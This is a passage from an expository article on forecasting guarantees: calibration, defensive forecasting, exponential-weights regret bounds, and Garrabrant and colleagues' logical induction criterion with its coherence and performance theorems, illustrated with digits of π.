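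With ten permitted forecasts (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) and 1,000 days, the expected calibration error is at most 10 percentage points. Rounding accounts for up to 5 points and chance for up to another 5. An error of 1/N takes N³ days by this argument, so an error of 1 point takes a million days. The proof doesn't construct the strategy, but other authors have since done so.

The guarantee requires the adversary to choose the outcome without knowing the result of the random draw. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual assumption as an adversary who sees everything the forecaster does except the randomization. The digits of π satisfy this requirement because they don't depend on the draw. The self-referential statements satisfy it only if the program uses a real source of randomness. A program that uses a pseudorandom generator with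 a fixed starting value is deterministic, so a statement can describe its exact output.

### Defensive forecasting

Vovk describes two natural "cheats" for getting around Dawid's example. One is to randomize the forecasts, and the other is to keep them deterministic but allow only continuous tests. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) develops the second approach as a game between a Forecaster and a Skeptic who bets against the forecasts.

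Before each forecast, the Skeptic announces a rule S that gives a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p. A positive stake is a bet that the event will happen, and a negative stake is a bet that it won't. The Forecaster then announces p, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Skeptic gains S(p) × (y − p). A Skeptic who becomes rich has shown that the forecasts are bad. The only restriction is that S must be continuous, so a very small change in the forecast changes the stake only slightly.

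The Forecaster can prevent the Skeptic from ever gaining anything:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, the Forecaster announces that p. The stake is zero, so the Skeptic gains nothing.
- If S is positive everywhere, the Forecaster announces 1. The Skeptic's gain is S(1) × (y − 1), which is zero or negative.
- If S is negative everywhere, the Forecaster announces 0. The Skeptic's gain is S(0) × y, which is also zero or negative.

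There is no other possibility, because a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another must equal zero somewhere in between (the intermediate value theorem). A computer can approximate such a p by repeatedly halving the interval in which the sign changes.

To profit from Dawid's adversary, the Skeptic would stake +1 when p is below 0.5 and −1 otherwise, which earns at least 0.5 every day. But this stake jumps at p = 0.5 without passing through zero. A continuous stake could fall steadily from +1 at p = 0.49 to −1 at p = 0.51. It would be zero at p = 0.5, so the Forecaster would announce 0.5 and the Skeptic would gain nothing.

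Defeating this one rule isn't enough for calibration, since a forecaster could announce 50% every day while the event never happens. To test calibration, the Skeptic divides the money among many accounts. For each narrow range of forecasts, the Skeptic uses one account to bet that the event happens more often than the forecasts imply, and another to bet that it happens less often. Each stake is proportional to the money in the account and fades smoothly to zero at the edges of the range. The sum of these stakes is still continuous, so the Forecaster can find a single p that prevents the total from growing. No account can then grow large, so the forecasts are nearly calibrated in every range that comes up often enough.

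Against Dawid's adversary, these forecasts approach 0.5. They are still miscalibrated if forecasts just below 0.5 are separated from the rest, but Vovk and colleagues point out that nobody who measures forecasts with finite precision could notice. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) shows that the randomized version follows from the continuous one by smoothing the Skeptic's bets. Rounding at random has a similar effect. For example, a forecast of 89% can become 90% with probability 0.8 and 85% with probability 0.2, so a small change in the forecast only slightly changes the chance of each announcement. Logical inductors use the continuous approach, and their traders' bets must also vary continuously with the market prices.

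Some properties that a forecaster can guarantee in this way are nearly worthless. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes two such requirements. One is that the average forecast match the average outcome in the long run. A forecaster can satisfy it by giving 0 on the first day and then repeating the previous day's outcome, because the sums of the forecasts and the outcomes never differ by more than 1. The other is to give upper limits that hold 90% of the time. A forecaster can do this without looking at any data by announcing infinity on 90% of days and minus infinity on the rest.

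### Regret and exponential weights

Regret, unlike calibration, measures how well a forecaster did compared with alternatives, which researchers call "experts". Experts can be people, programs or fixed rules. The exponential weights algorithm, also called Hedge, keeps regret low whatever the outcomes.

Each of N experts starts with a weight of 1. After every round, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number that sets the learning speed. It then follows an expert picked at random, with probability proportional to the weights (*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, 2025). If the loss is the Brier score, it can instead announce the weighted average of the experts' forecasts and do at least as well.

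If every loss is between 0 and 1 and there are T rounds, the right choice of η gives

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

The proof bounds the total weight, which starts at N. If the algorithm's expected loss in a round is ℓ, Hoeffding's lemma shows that the total weight is multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T rounds, the total is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the algorithm's total expected loss. The total is also at least the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is that expert's total loss. Taking logarithms gives L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. This bound is smallest when its two terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T). *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) uses the same argument about total weight to combine forecasts of electricity demand.

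With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and each term of the bound is about 93, so the algorithm loses at most about 186 units more than the best expert, or 0.019 per round. An expert that has lost 100 units more than another has less than a thousandth of the other's weight.

The proof assumes no probability distribution over the outcomes, and the bound holds even against an adversary who knows all the weights. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a careful analysis of the algorithm matches the known lower bound, so there is little room for improvement when the losses can be anything between 0 and 1. The Brier score allows a much better result. Perdomo and Recht use defensive forecasting to keep total regret to at most (ln N)/2 for any number of rounds.

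| Experts | Rounds | Maximum regret, any loss from 0 to 1 | The same per round | Maximum regret, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 107 | 0.011 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 186 | 0.019 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 263 | 0.026 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,858 | 0.002 | 3.5 |

Suppose 1,000 experts each give a fixed probability to "this digit is a 7" at every decimal place, ranging from 0.1% for one expert to 100% for another. Over the first 10,000 decimals of π, the best of them gives about 10% and has a total Brier score of roughly 900. A forecaster with the guarantee in the last column scores at most 3.5 more than that. If one of the experts is replaced with a program that computes the digits, that expert scores 0, so the forecaster's total is at most 3.5. As Perdomo and Recht emphasize, the forecasts are only as good as the baseline, and nobody can guarantee in advance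 that the baseline is good. The forecaster also has to run the experts, which takes a lot of computation if one of them computes distant digits of π.

Bayesian reasoning also has a regret guarantee. The log loss of a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose a Bayesian gives an equal prior probability of 1/N to each of N hypotheses. The probability the Bayesian gives to the whole sequence of outcomes is then at least 1/N times the probability given by the best hypothesis. So the Bayesian's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most ln N, or about 6.9 for 1,000 hypotheses. This holds for every sequence, even if all the hypotheses are false. But it only guarantees that the Bayesian does nearly as well as the best hypothesis considered, so it doesn't help the reasoner whose only hypothesis is that 91% of digits are nines.

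### What "unconditional" can mean for mathematical facts

Frequentist guarantees usually concern repeated samples, but recalculating a digit of π always gives the same answer. A guarantee about mathematical forecasts can instead cover every possible sequence of answers, an average over problems drawn from a stated distribution, or every test in some class.

The regret bounds above hold for every sequence, including the digits of π, so they require no assumption about how those digits behave. But the algorithm has to learn its losses as it goes along. Feedback matters even for Dawid's prior-relative result. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated, but one without such feedback expects it only under further conditions. In mathematics, proofs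 often arrive late or never. An algorithm that has been scored on the first trillion digits has no guarantee for the 10¹⁰⁰th. A bound on total regret also allows all the extra loss to fall on the few questions that someone cares about.

An average score over a distribution of problems treats the choice of question as random, rather than the answer. For example, the 10% forecaster's average Brier score on the first million decimals of π is 0.0898, which is also its expected score at a decimal place picked at random from that million. Using the average to predict scores on the questions people will ask assumes that those questions come from the same distribution.

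That assumption can matter a lot. About one in 230 numbers with up to 100 digits is prime, so a program that calls every such number composite is right more than 99% of the time on random ones. But it is wrong about every prime, so it would be useless to a cryptographer who needs to find them. Researchers who work on heuristic estimators also have to choose a distribution when they average an estimator's error over random neural networks.

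The strength of a guarantee that forecasts will pass every test in a class depends on which tests the class includes. Calibration alone is a small class. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give the example of outcomes that repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on the odd days and on the even days. But it fails a test that selects the days after two zeros, when the outcome is always 1. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomizing forecaster can pass every such test that a computer program can carry out.

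For mathematical facts, this class is too large to be useful to a limited reasoner. One computable test selects the places where the digit of π is 7, and another selects the rest. A forecaster that passes both must in effect compute the digits. The guarantee therefore has to limit the tester's computing time, as it must also limit that of whoever chooses the statements to score.

Even then, the forecaster may need far more time than the tester. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Vohra and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that runs in time proportional to the length of the data. The test reads the outcomes as a number followed by a list of its possible factors. It fails any forecaster who doesn't give high probability to a correct factorization when one appears. The test can check the factors by multiplying them, but a forecaster who is sure of passing must be able to factor the numbers.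 Foster and Vohra thought it unlikely that any efficient method could do that.

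## How does the logical induction criterion define good reasoning?

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues define good reasoning with the logical induction criterion, which a reasoner meets if no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the setting as a stock market in which every sentence of arithmetic is a stock and its price is the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true.

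### Markets, deductive processes and worlds

A market is a program that takes a day number and a sentence and returns a price between 0 and 1. A price of 0.3 means that on that day anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents, and the share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. This definition doesn't require prices to obey the laws of probability or to stay similar from one day to the next, so any such requirement has to come from the bets.

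Only the prices that the reasoner has actually worked out count as its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with sentences such as "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even". Most people know at once that this one is true, but they have to count when the row of ones is long. The authors picture the reasoner filling in a huge spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column each day. The spreadsheet doesn't include beliefs that the reasoner could have reached by counting but didn't.

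A deductive process is a program that releases a growing, finite list of sentences. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences. To be plausible on day n, a world need only make every sentence released so far true and treat "and", "or" and "not" in the usual way. A plausible world can therefore make both "the program outputs 0 on input 7" and "the program outputs 1 on input 7" true until the deductive process releases something that rules this out. The advantage of this weak requirement is that a program can check it for any finite set of sentences by going through a finite truth table, whereas no program can decide in general whether some sentences are consistent with all of arithmetic.

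As a result, the reasoner receives very little information. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a typical day's release as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false", without any indication of what the numbered sentences are about.

### Traders

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. The strategy lists sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy, where a negative number means a sale. The formulas can refer to today's prices and all earlier ones. The allowed operations are addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a restricted form of division that never divides by zero.

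For example, a trader that doesn't know what φ means could still compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", buy the cheaper one and sell the other, in an amount equal to the price difference. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ". It collects 1 cent, and the two holdings cancel out in every plausible world.

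A trader is efficiently computable if an algorithm can output its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Computing the market's prices may take far longer, but the algorithm doesn't have to compute them because the strategy's formulas can refer to them as variables.

In a larger example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each, and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents, for a net payment of $2.47. If the deductive process has released "1 + 1 = 2" but hasn't settled the conjecture, the trader gains 53 cents in plausible worlds where the conjecture is true and $1.53 in those where it is false. If the process hasn't released "1 + 1 = 2" either, there is a plausible world in which the trader loses money on every part of the trade,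 for a total loss of $6.47.

### What counts as exploiting a market

A trader's net worth in a world is its cash, which may be negative, plus the value of its shares in that world. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worthless, so its net worth there is −$4.50. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is up 50 cents per share, or $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader is never down more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

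The table compares this trader with two others that do not exploit the market.

| What happens | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth | Exploits the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader buys "1 + 1 = 2" daily at 50 cents forever | −$4.50 | No limit | Yes |
| The same, but the price rises to $1 on day 1,000 and stays there | −$4.50 | $499.50 | No |
| The trader buys "Peano arithmetic is consistent" daily at 50 cents forever | No limit | No limit | No |

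In the second row, the market has made a foolish mistake for 999 days and lost about $500. The criterion permits this, as it would any finite loss. In the third row, the trader is probably right, since nearly all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But if it is consistent, its axioms can't prove that it is, so there are always plausible worlds in which the shares are worthless. After 1,000 days the trader is up $500 in some plausible worlds and down $500 in others.

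A trader can profit from undecidable sentences by combining them. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ on its own. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is then up at least $5, even though neither sentence will ever be proved. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can keep buying and exploit it.

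To exploit a market, a trader also has to limit its possible losses. Suppose the price of a sentence keeps rising and falling. A trader buys 10 shares when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It makes a profit every time, but the possible loss on each new purchase grows faster than the profits from earlier ones. Its net worth has no lower limit, so it doesn't exploit the market. A trader that uses the same strategy but never holds more than one share does exploit it.

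### Why a trader's bets must vary continuously

Some sentences refer to the market's own prices. For example, each self-referential statement from the previous section is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents.

A trader that could buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any price of 50 cents or more would gain at least 50 cents on every such sentence. The deductive process will eventually settle each sentence, because running the market's program for that day is enough to prove or disprove it. If the trader waited for each bet to settle before making the next, it would never risk more than 50 cents. It would therefore exploit every possible market, so no reasoner could meet the criterion.

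Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this trader by allowing only formulas that vary continuously with the prices. A trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones must then make no trade at some price in between, and the market can use that price, as in defensive forecasting. A continuous trader behaves as if it sees prices with limited precision, since a small enough change in price hardly affects its trades.

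With this restriction, the prices of these sentences approach 50 cents. If the sentences instead say "below 80 cents", the prices approach 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably predict which side they will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend can read their beliefs with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely the person is to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if they become doubtful, it becomes true, so their confidence ends up very close to 80%.

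The restriction weakens the criterion. A discontinuous trader could still take money from any market on these sentences, but the criterion doesn't count those losses. This seems a reasonable concession, because no choice of price would avoid them.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a program that meets the criterion. Their algorithm simulates the traders, merges them into one, and chooses prices at which the merged trader gains almost nothing.

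The algorithm needs a list of all efficiently computable traders, but no program can determine in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time. The list therefore pairs every program with every polynomial, which ensures that it includes every efficiently computable trader. On day n, the algorithm uses only the first n pairs, so the work stays finite. It runs each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows, and a program that hasn't produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day.

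Some of these traders would take unlimited risks, so the algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It shrinks a copy's trades whenever they could take its losses beyond its budget in some plausible world. If the original trader's losses have ever reached that budget in a plausible world, the copy stops trading.

The trader who buys "1 + 1 = 2" every day shows why the copies need different budgets. The copy with $4 buys eight shares at 50 cents and then has to stop, two days before the proof appears. It makes $4 and never trades again. The copy with $5 can cover the worst loss of $4.50, so it keeps trading and its profits grow forever. The budget a trader needs can't be determined in advance, so the algorithm includes a copy for every budget. On any given day, the copies above a certain budget all make the same trades, so the algorithm can add them together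 in one step.

The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), and the merged trader makes the weighted sum of all the copies' trades. Each copy can lose at most its budget, so the merged trader can lose at most the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b, which is $2. If any copy has unlimited gains, the merged trader does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of those gains and loses at most $2 on the rest. For example, if the trader that buys "1 + 1 = 2" is first on the list, its $5 copy has a weight of 1/64. If the price stayed at 50 cents for 10,000 days, this copy would make $5,000 and contribute about $78, so the merged trader would gain at least $76.

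The algorithm then has to find prices that the merged trader can't profit from. One possible rule adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. If the trader would buy 3 − 10p shares of a sentence at price p, the rule leaves a price of 0.3 unchanged because the trader buys nothing at that price. If the trader would buy two shares at any price, the rule raises the price to $1, where buying can't make a profit because a share is never worth more than $1. Selling at a price of 0 can't make a profit either. Prices that the rule leaves unchanged therefore never allow a profit in any world.

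With a single sentence, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that such a price exists. But the merged trader trades many sentences at once, and how much it buys of one can depend on the prices of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Under this theorem, any continuous function from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. Each sentence is one dimension of the cube. The exact solution may involve irrational prices, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the merged trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in every world. That is at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on, so the total gain stays below $1.

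So no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. If one did, the merged trader would have unlimited gains, but it never gains as much as $1. In the example, the $5 copy's profits on "1 + 1 = 2" can't bring the merged trader $1, even after it has lost $2 elsewhere, so the market must stop charging 50 cents within 384 days.

### The criterion as a weakened Dutch book condition

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their criterion to meet only two of the demands they collected from earlier writers, that the method be computable and that nobody can exploit it in practice, but ten others turned out to follow. They compare this to the way the laws of probability follow from avoiding Dutch books, and describe the criterion as a weaker version of that condition. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues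 refer to Dutch book arguments with "computable bookies". The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan also calls the criterion a weak "no Dutch book" condition in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a post introducing the original paper.

Seen this way, the criterion answers Eells's complaint that a bookmaker needs only one fact the reasoner doesn't know to win money. The bookmaker must find such facts with an efficient strategy and keep finding them so that the winnings grow without limit. This reading also explains why the criterion leads to coherence. If the prices of φ and "not φ" total 90 cents day after day, a trader can buy both and make 10 cents a day without knowing anything about φ.

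It also covers inaccurate forecasts. Any winning bet on a statement that the axioms settle counts as a Dutch book, as it did for the bookmaker who had computed a digit of π. Suppose a market charges 91 cents for "the digit is a 9" at every distant decimal place of π. A trader can sell one share at a time and wait for each digit to be computed. If about a tenth of the digits continue to be nines, the trader makes about 81 cents per share on average. Each winning sale is technically a Dutch book, but the trader doesn't know any of the digits when it sells. It makes money only because the market's forecasts are inaccurate.

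The comparison with Dutch books fails for undecidable statements. Suppose the price of "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" falls toward zero, and a trader buys one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader never spends more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it owns grows without limit. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, there are always plausible worlds in which every share is worth $1, so the trader exploits the market even though it will never collect anything. A Dutch book has to make money whatever happens, but this strategy loses up to $1 in every world where the statement is false.

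A Dutch book condition is also a weak constraint on how beliefs change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that philosophers have extended such arguments to rules for changing beliefs, such as conditioning. Vovk (2023), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, proves that this kind of coherence alone does not restrict how one day's forecasts relate to the next day's. Any sequence of forecasts could have come from someone who conditioned on information that the record leaves out. A weather office, for instance, learns much more each morning than whether it rained the day before. Vovk adds that a forecaster with limited computing power may change a forecast just by thinking further about old information, as a reasoner does in mathematics.

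A price that moves from 20 cents to 80 cents doesn't violate coherence. But if it keeps moving back and forth forever, a trader can repeatedly buy one share at 20 cents and sell it at 80 cents, making 60 cents each time and never risking more than 20 cents. The logical induction criterion rules out such prices. The trader's profit isn't certain when it buys, because the price might stay low, so this is a Dutch book only in a loose sense.

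### The criterion as a guarantee against a class of opponents

Vovk contrasts coherence with a stronger property called agreement with reality. A forecaster has this property if no opponent who can lose only a tiny amount makes a large gain. In Vovk's version, the opponent starts with a small sum, may not go into debt, and each day buys tickets on possible futures, which it sells at the next day's prices. The logical induction criterion has almost the same form, so it can be read as a performance guarantee. This reading explains why the criterion rules out the price that swings forever and the 91% forecasts for nines, even though neither trader exploiting them is certain of a profit when it bets.

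Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to methods that combine the advice of many experts, as methods with regret guarantees do, but their experts, the traders, don't have to make predictions. A trader can contribute one small correction, such as that φ and "not not φ" should have the same price, and otherwise do nothing. In the comments on Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, applies this idea to mathematical intuition. If mathematicians have some mental procedure for guessing correctly before there is a proof, then presumably an efficient program can trade on those guesses, and the market's probabilities must become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions. In the same discussion, the mathematician Mike Shulman had doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use can be written as neat sequences of paired statements,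 and Benson-Tilsen agreed. The guarantee covers a hunch only if it yields definite predictions that a program can bet on.

The guarantee doesn't assume a correct prior over mathematical facts. Traders early on the list get more weight, so the weights resemble a prior, but the proof works for every order of the list. A useful trader further down only takes longer to affect the prices.

However, the criterion measures performance in all plausible worlds, not just the real one. A market that sells "Peano arithmetic is consistent" for 50 cents every day gives away 50 cents a day if the statement is true, yet the buyer in the table doesn't exploit it. A market whose price for "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" falls to zero loses nothing if arithmetic is consistent, yet it fails the criterion. If arithmetic is consistent, someone who cares only about accuracy would object to the first market but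 not the second. The criterion instead covers every possibility that the axioms leave open, much as a Bayesian avoids probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything that might be true. For statements that the axioms settle, the difference between plausible worlds and reality eventually disappears, because the deductive process rules out every world with the wrong answer.

The two readings also treat the choice of traders differently. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time mainly for mathematical convenience, and they wrote in their 2017 paper that it is "not crucial to the definition". The same construction works with linear-time traders, though the resulting reasoner would be less capable. It would also work if the sentences described webcam pixels instead of arithmetic. If traders were powerful enough to compute the 10ⁿth digit of π by day n, the market would have to learn to price claims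 about those digits at nearly 0 or 1. With polynomial-time traders, 10% remains the right price as long as nobody has a fast way to predict the digits.

The criterion's dependence on a class of traders is awkward if the criterion is a Dutch book condition, since accepting a sure loss seems no more rational when the bookmaker needs a faster computer to find it. A performance guarantee, however, always applies to a specified set of opponents, just as a regret bound applies to a specified set of experts, so on that reading a reasoner can only be good relative to a class of traders.

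## Which proved properties concern coherence, and which concern performance?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove roughly 50 theorems about logical inductors. Most are easy to classify as coherence theorems, which compare prices with other prices, or performance theorems, which compare prices with truth values.

Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n, and φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are statements that a program can write down in polynomial time. tₙ is 1 if the axioms prove φₙ and 0 if they refute it. If the axioms are consistent, the theorems hold for every market that meets the criterion. The usual way to prove them is to suppose that a market lacks the property and describe an efficient trader that would exploit that market.

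### Prices that agree with other prices

The convergence theorem says that the price of every sentence settles down, so that the limit

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ)

exists. The proof uses the trader that keeps buying one share at 20 cents and selling it at 80 cents, but makes its trades vary continuously with the price. The trader starts buying at 35 cents and owns a full share by the time the price reaches 20 cents. It starts selling at 65 cents and has sold everything at 80 cents, so each round trip still earns at least 30 cents.

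Limit coherence says that these final prices satisfy Gaifman's three conditions. For example, if the axioms prove that φ and ψ cannot both be true, then

P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

Suppose instead that the prices approach 30 cents for φ, 20 cents for ψ and 60 cents for "φ or ψ". A trader waits until the deductive process has ruled out "φ and ψ" and the prices have nearly settled. Every day after that, it sells a share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents and buys one share each of φ and ψ for 50 cents in total. The payouts cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader makes 10 cents a day. The right starting day can simply be written into the trader's program, because the criterion rules out exploitation by any efficient trader, including one that has the right day by luck.

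A method can have both of these properties without ever making a useful prediction, so the more interesting coherence theorems concern prices on day n. Suppose that for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of k statements is true. Then the sum of their prices on day n approaches 1:

Pₙ(φₙ¹) + … + Pₙ(φₙᵏ) → 1.

If the axioms prove only that at most one of several statements is true, the sum of their probabilities can exceed 1 by no more than an error that shrinks to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. If the prices of the three possible outputs on input n add up to $1.20, a trader can sell one share of each. When the program finishes, the trader pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents. Until then, there may be plausible worlds in which all three statements are true and the trader is down $1.80. The trader therefore waits for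 each sale to settle before making another, and it exploits the market if the total is too high infinitely often. The prices must add up correctly by day n, even though the program may take far longer than n days to run.

A more general theorem, affine coherence, covers any linear inequality between truth values that an efficient program can list. For example, suppose that exactly three of seven statements are true, but nobody can tell which. The seven prices must then add up to nearly 3. If the deductive process refutes one statement and its price falls to zero, the other six prices must together rise to nearly 3. Affine coherence and limit coherence together imply inductive coherence, so logical inductors have that property too.

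None of these theorems rules out a price of 91 cents for "the digit is a 9" and 1 cent for each of the other nine digits, because those prices add up to $1.

### Prices that agree with the facts

Provability induction says that if every φₙ is a theorem, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1,

and if the axioms refute every φₙ, the price approaches 0. If the price of the nth theorem were 90 cents or less infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents of profit and do it again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked the unproved claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan. After enough of them had turned out to be true, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones whose proofs were still out of reach.

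The theorem has consequences for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can answer for every program. If an efficient method generates programs that all halt, the price of "the nth program halts" on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the programs take extremely long to run. If the programs never halt and the axioms can't prove this, that price need not approach zero. But the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" does approach zero for any computable function f, however fast it grows.

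Provability induction is a performance theorem because it compares prices with truth values. It also concerns coherence, since Gaifman's first condition requires theorems to have probability 1 and inductive coherence already implies the same result. One proof in the paper derives part of limit coherence from provability induction. Another derives provability induction from a theorem about frequencies, by treating a list of theorems as a sequence in which 100% of the statements are true. Agreeing with the logic and being right are the same thing when an efficient pattern determines all the answers, but they differ when there is no such pattern, as seems to be the case for distant digits of π.

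Garrabrant and colleagues handle those digits with a definition of apparent randomness. A weighting assigns each statement φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. With weights of only 0 and 1, this amounts to selecting some of the statements. The weights may depend continuously on market prices up to day i, and an efficient program must be able to write down the formula for them. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting, the weighted fraction of true statements approaches p:

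Σ wᵢtᵢ / Σ wᵢ → p.

In that case, the theorem on learning pseudorandom frequencies says that

Pₙ(φₙ) → p.

Suppose the statements "the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7" are pseudorandom with frequency 10%, but the market keeps selling shares in them for 5 cents. A trader can buy these shares while never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled statements. About a tenth of the shares pay $1, so on average the trader gets back 10 cents for every 5 cents it spends. Once the frequency of sevens among its purchases has settled near 10%, the proof guarantees a net worth of at least 1 cent per share bought, minus $1, which is at least $9 after 1,000 shares. For the same reason, the theorem rules out the 91% forecasts for nines, even though all the coherence theorems allow them.

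The theorem assumes that these digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense, but nobody has proved that, or even that π is normal. If a weighting could pick out places where 20% of the digits are sevens, the theorem would not apply. The theorem does not assume that the reasoner's prior is right.

The theorems on bias cover that case too, because they don't assume any kind of randomness. The bias after n statements is the weighted average of price minus truth value:

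Bₙ = Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, with both sums running from i = 1 to n.

Under recurring unbiasedness, for any sequence of statements that the axioms settle and any allowed weighting, the bias Bₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to 0. A market that charged 10 cents in those places where 20% of the digits are sevens would violate this, because its bias there would approach −10 percentage points.

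Recurring calibration is the special case in which the weighting selects statements with prices between a and b, with weights that fade to zero at the edges of the range. If infinitely much weight falls in the range, then the weighted fraction of true statements,

Σ wᵢtᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

converges to a number between a and b, if it converges at all. Otherwise it still comes arbitrarily close to some such number infinitely often. So if the market prices infinitely many statements at about 80 cents, and the fraction of them that are true settles down, about 80% are true.

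Unbiasedness from feedback replaces "infinitely often" with "eventually". It says that

Bₙ → 0

if the weighting leaves enough time between the statements it selects. By the day of each selected statement, a program must be able to compute the truth value of the previous one, in time at most proportional to the number of that day.

The trader in this proof starts with $1, buys a tenth of a share for each dollar it has, and sells on the next selected day. By then the truth value is easy to compute, so the price must be close to it. The trader can't lose more than its original dollar. If the market has underpriced the selected statements by more than 30 cents on average, the natural logarithm of the trader's wealth is at least 0.01 times the number of full-weight bets, minus a constant. The constant covers early days when prices were slow to reflect known answers. Over 1,000 full-weight bets,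 this lower bound on its wealth grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the underpricing keeps returning to that level, the trader exploits the market.

### Clusters of statements that share a truth value

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example that shows why these theorems need the phrase "infinitely often". It is a sequence of statements grouped into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each cluster are all true if a certain digit of π is even and all false if it is odd. The position of the digit grows so fast from one cluster to the next that nobody can compute the digit until long after the cluster has passed. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give every statement a probability of 50%.

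Suppose the first four clusters turn out to be true, false, true and false.

| Statements so far | True so far | Fraction true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 111 | 101 | 91% |
| 202 | 101 | 50% |
| 1,111 | 101 | 9% |

By the end of each cluster, that cluster contains at least 90% of all the statements so far, so the fraction of true statements is either at least 90% or at most 10%, whatever the digits are. The 50% forecasts are then off by at least 40 percentage points. The calibration looks good only briefly, in the middle of a cluster, and this happens more rarely as the clusters grow.

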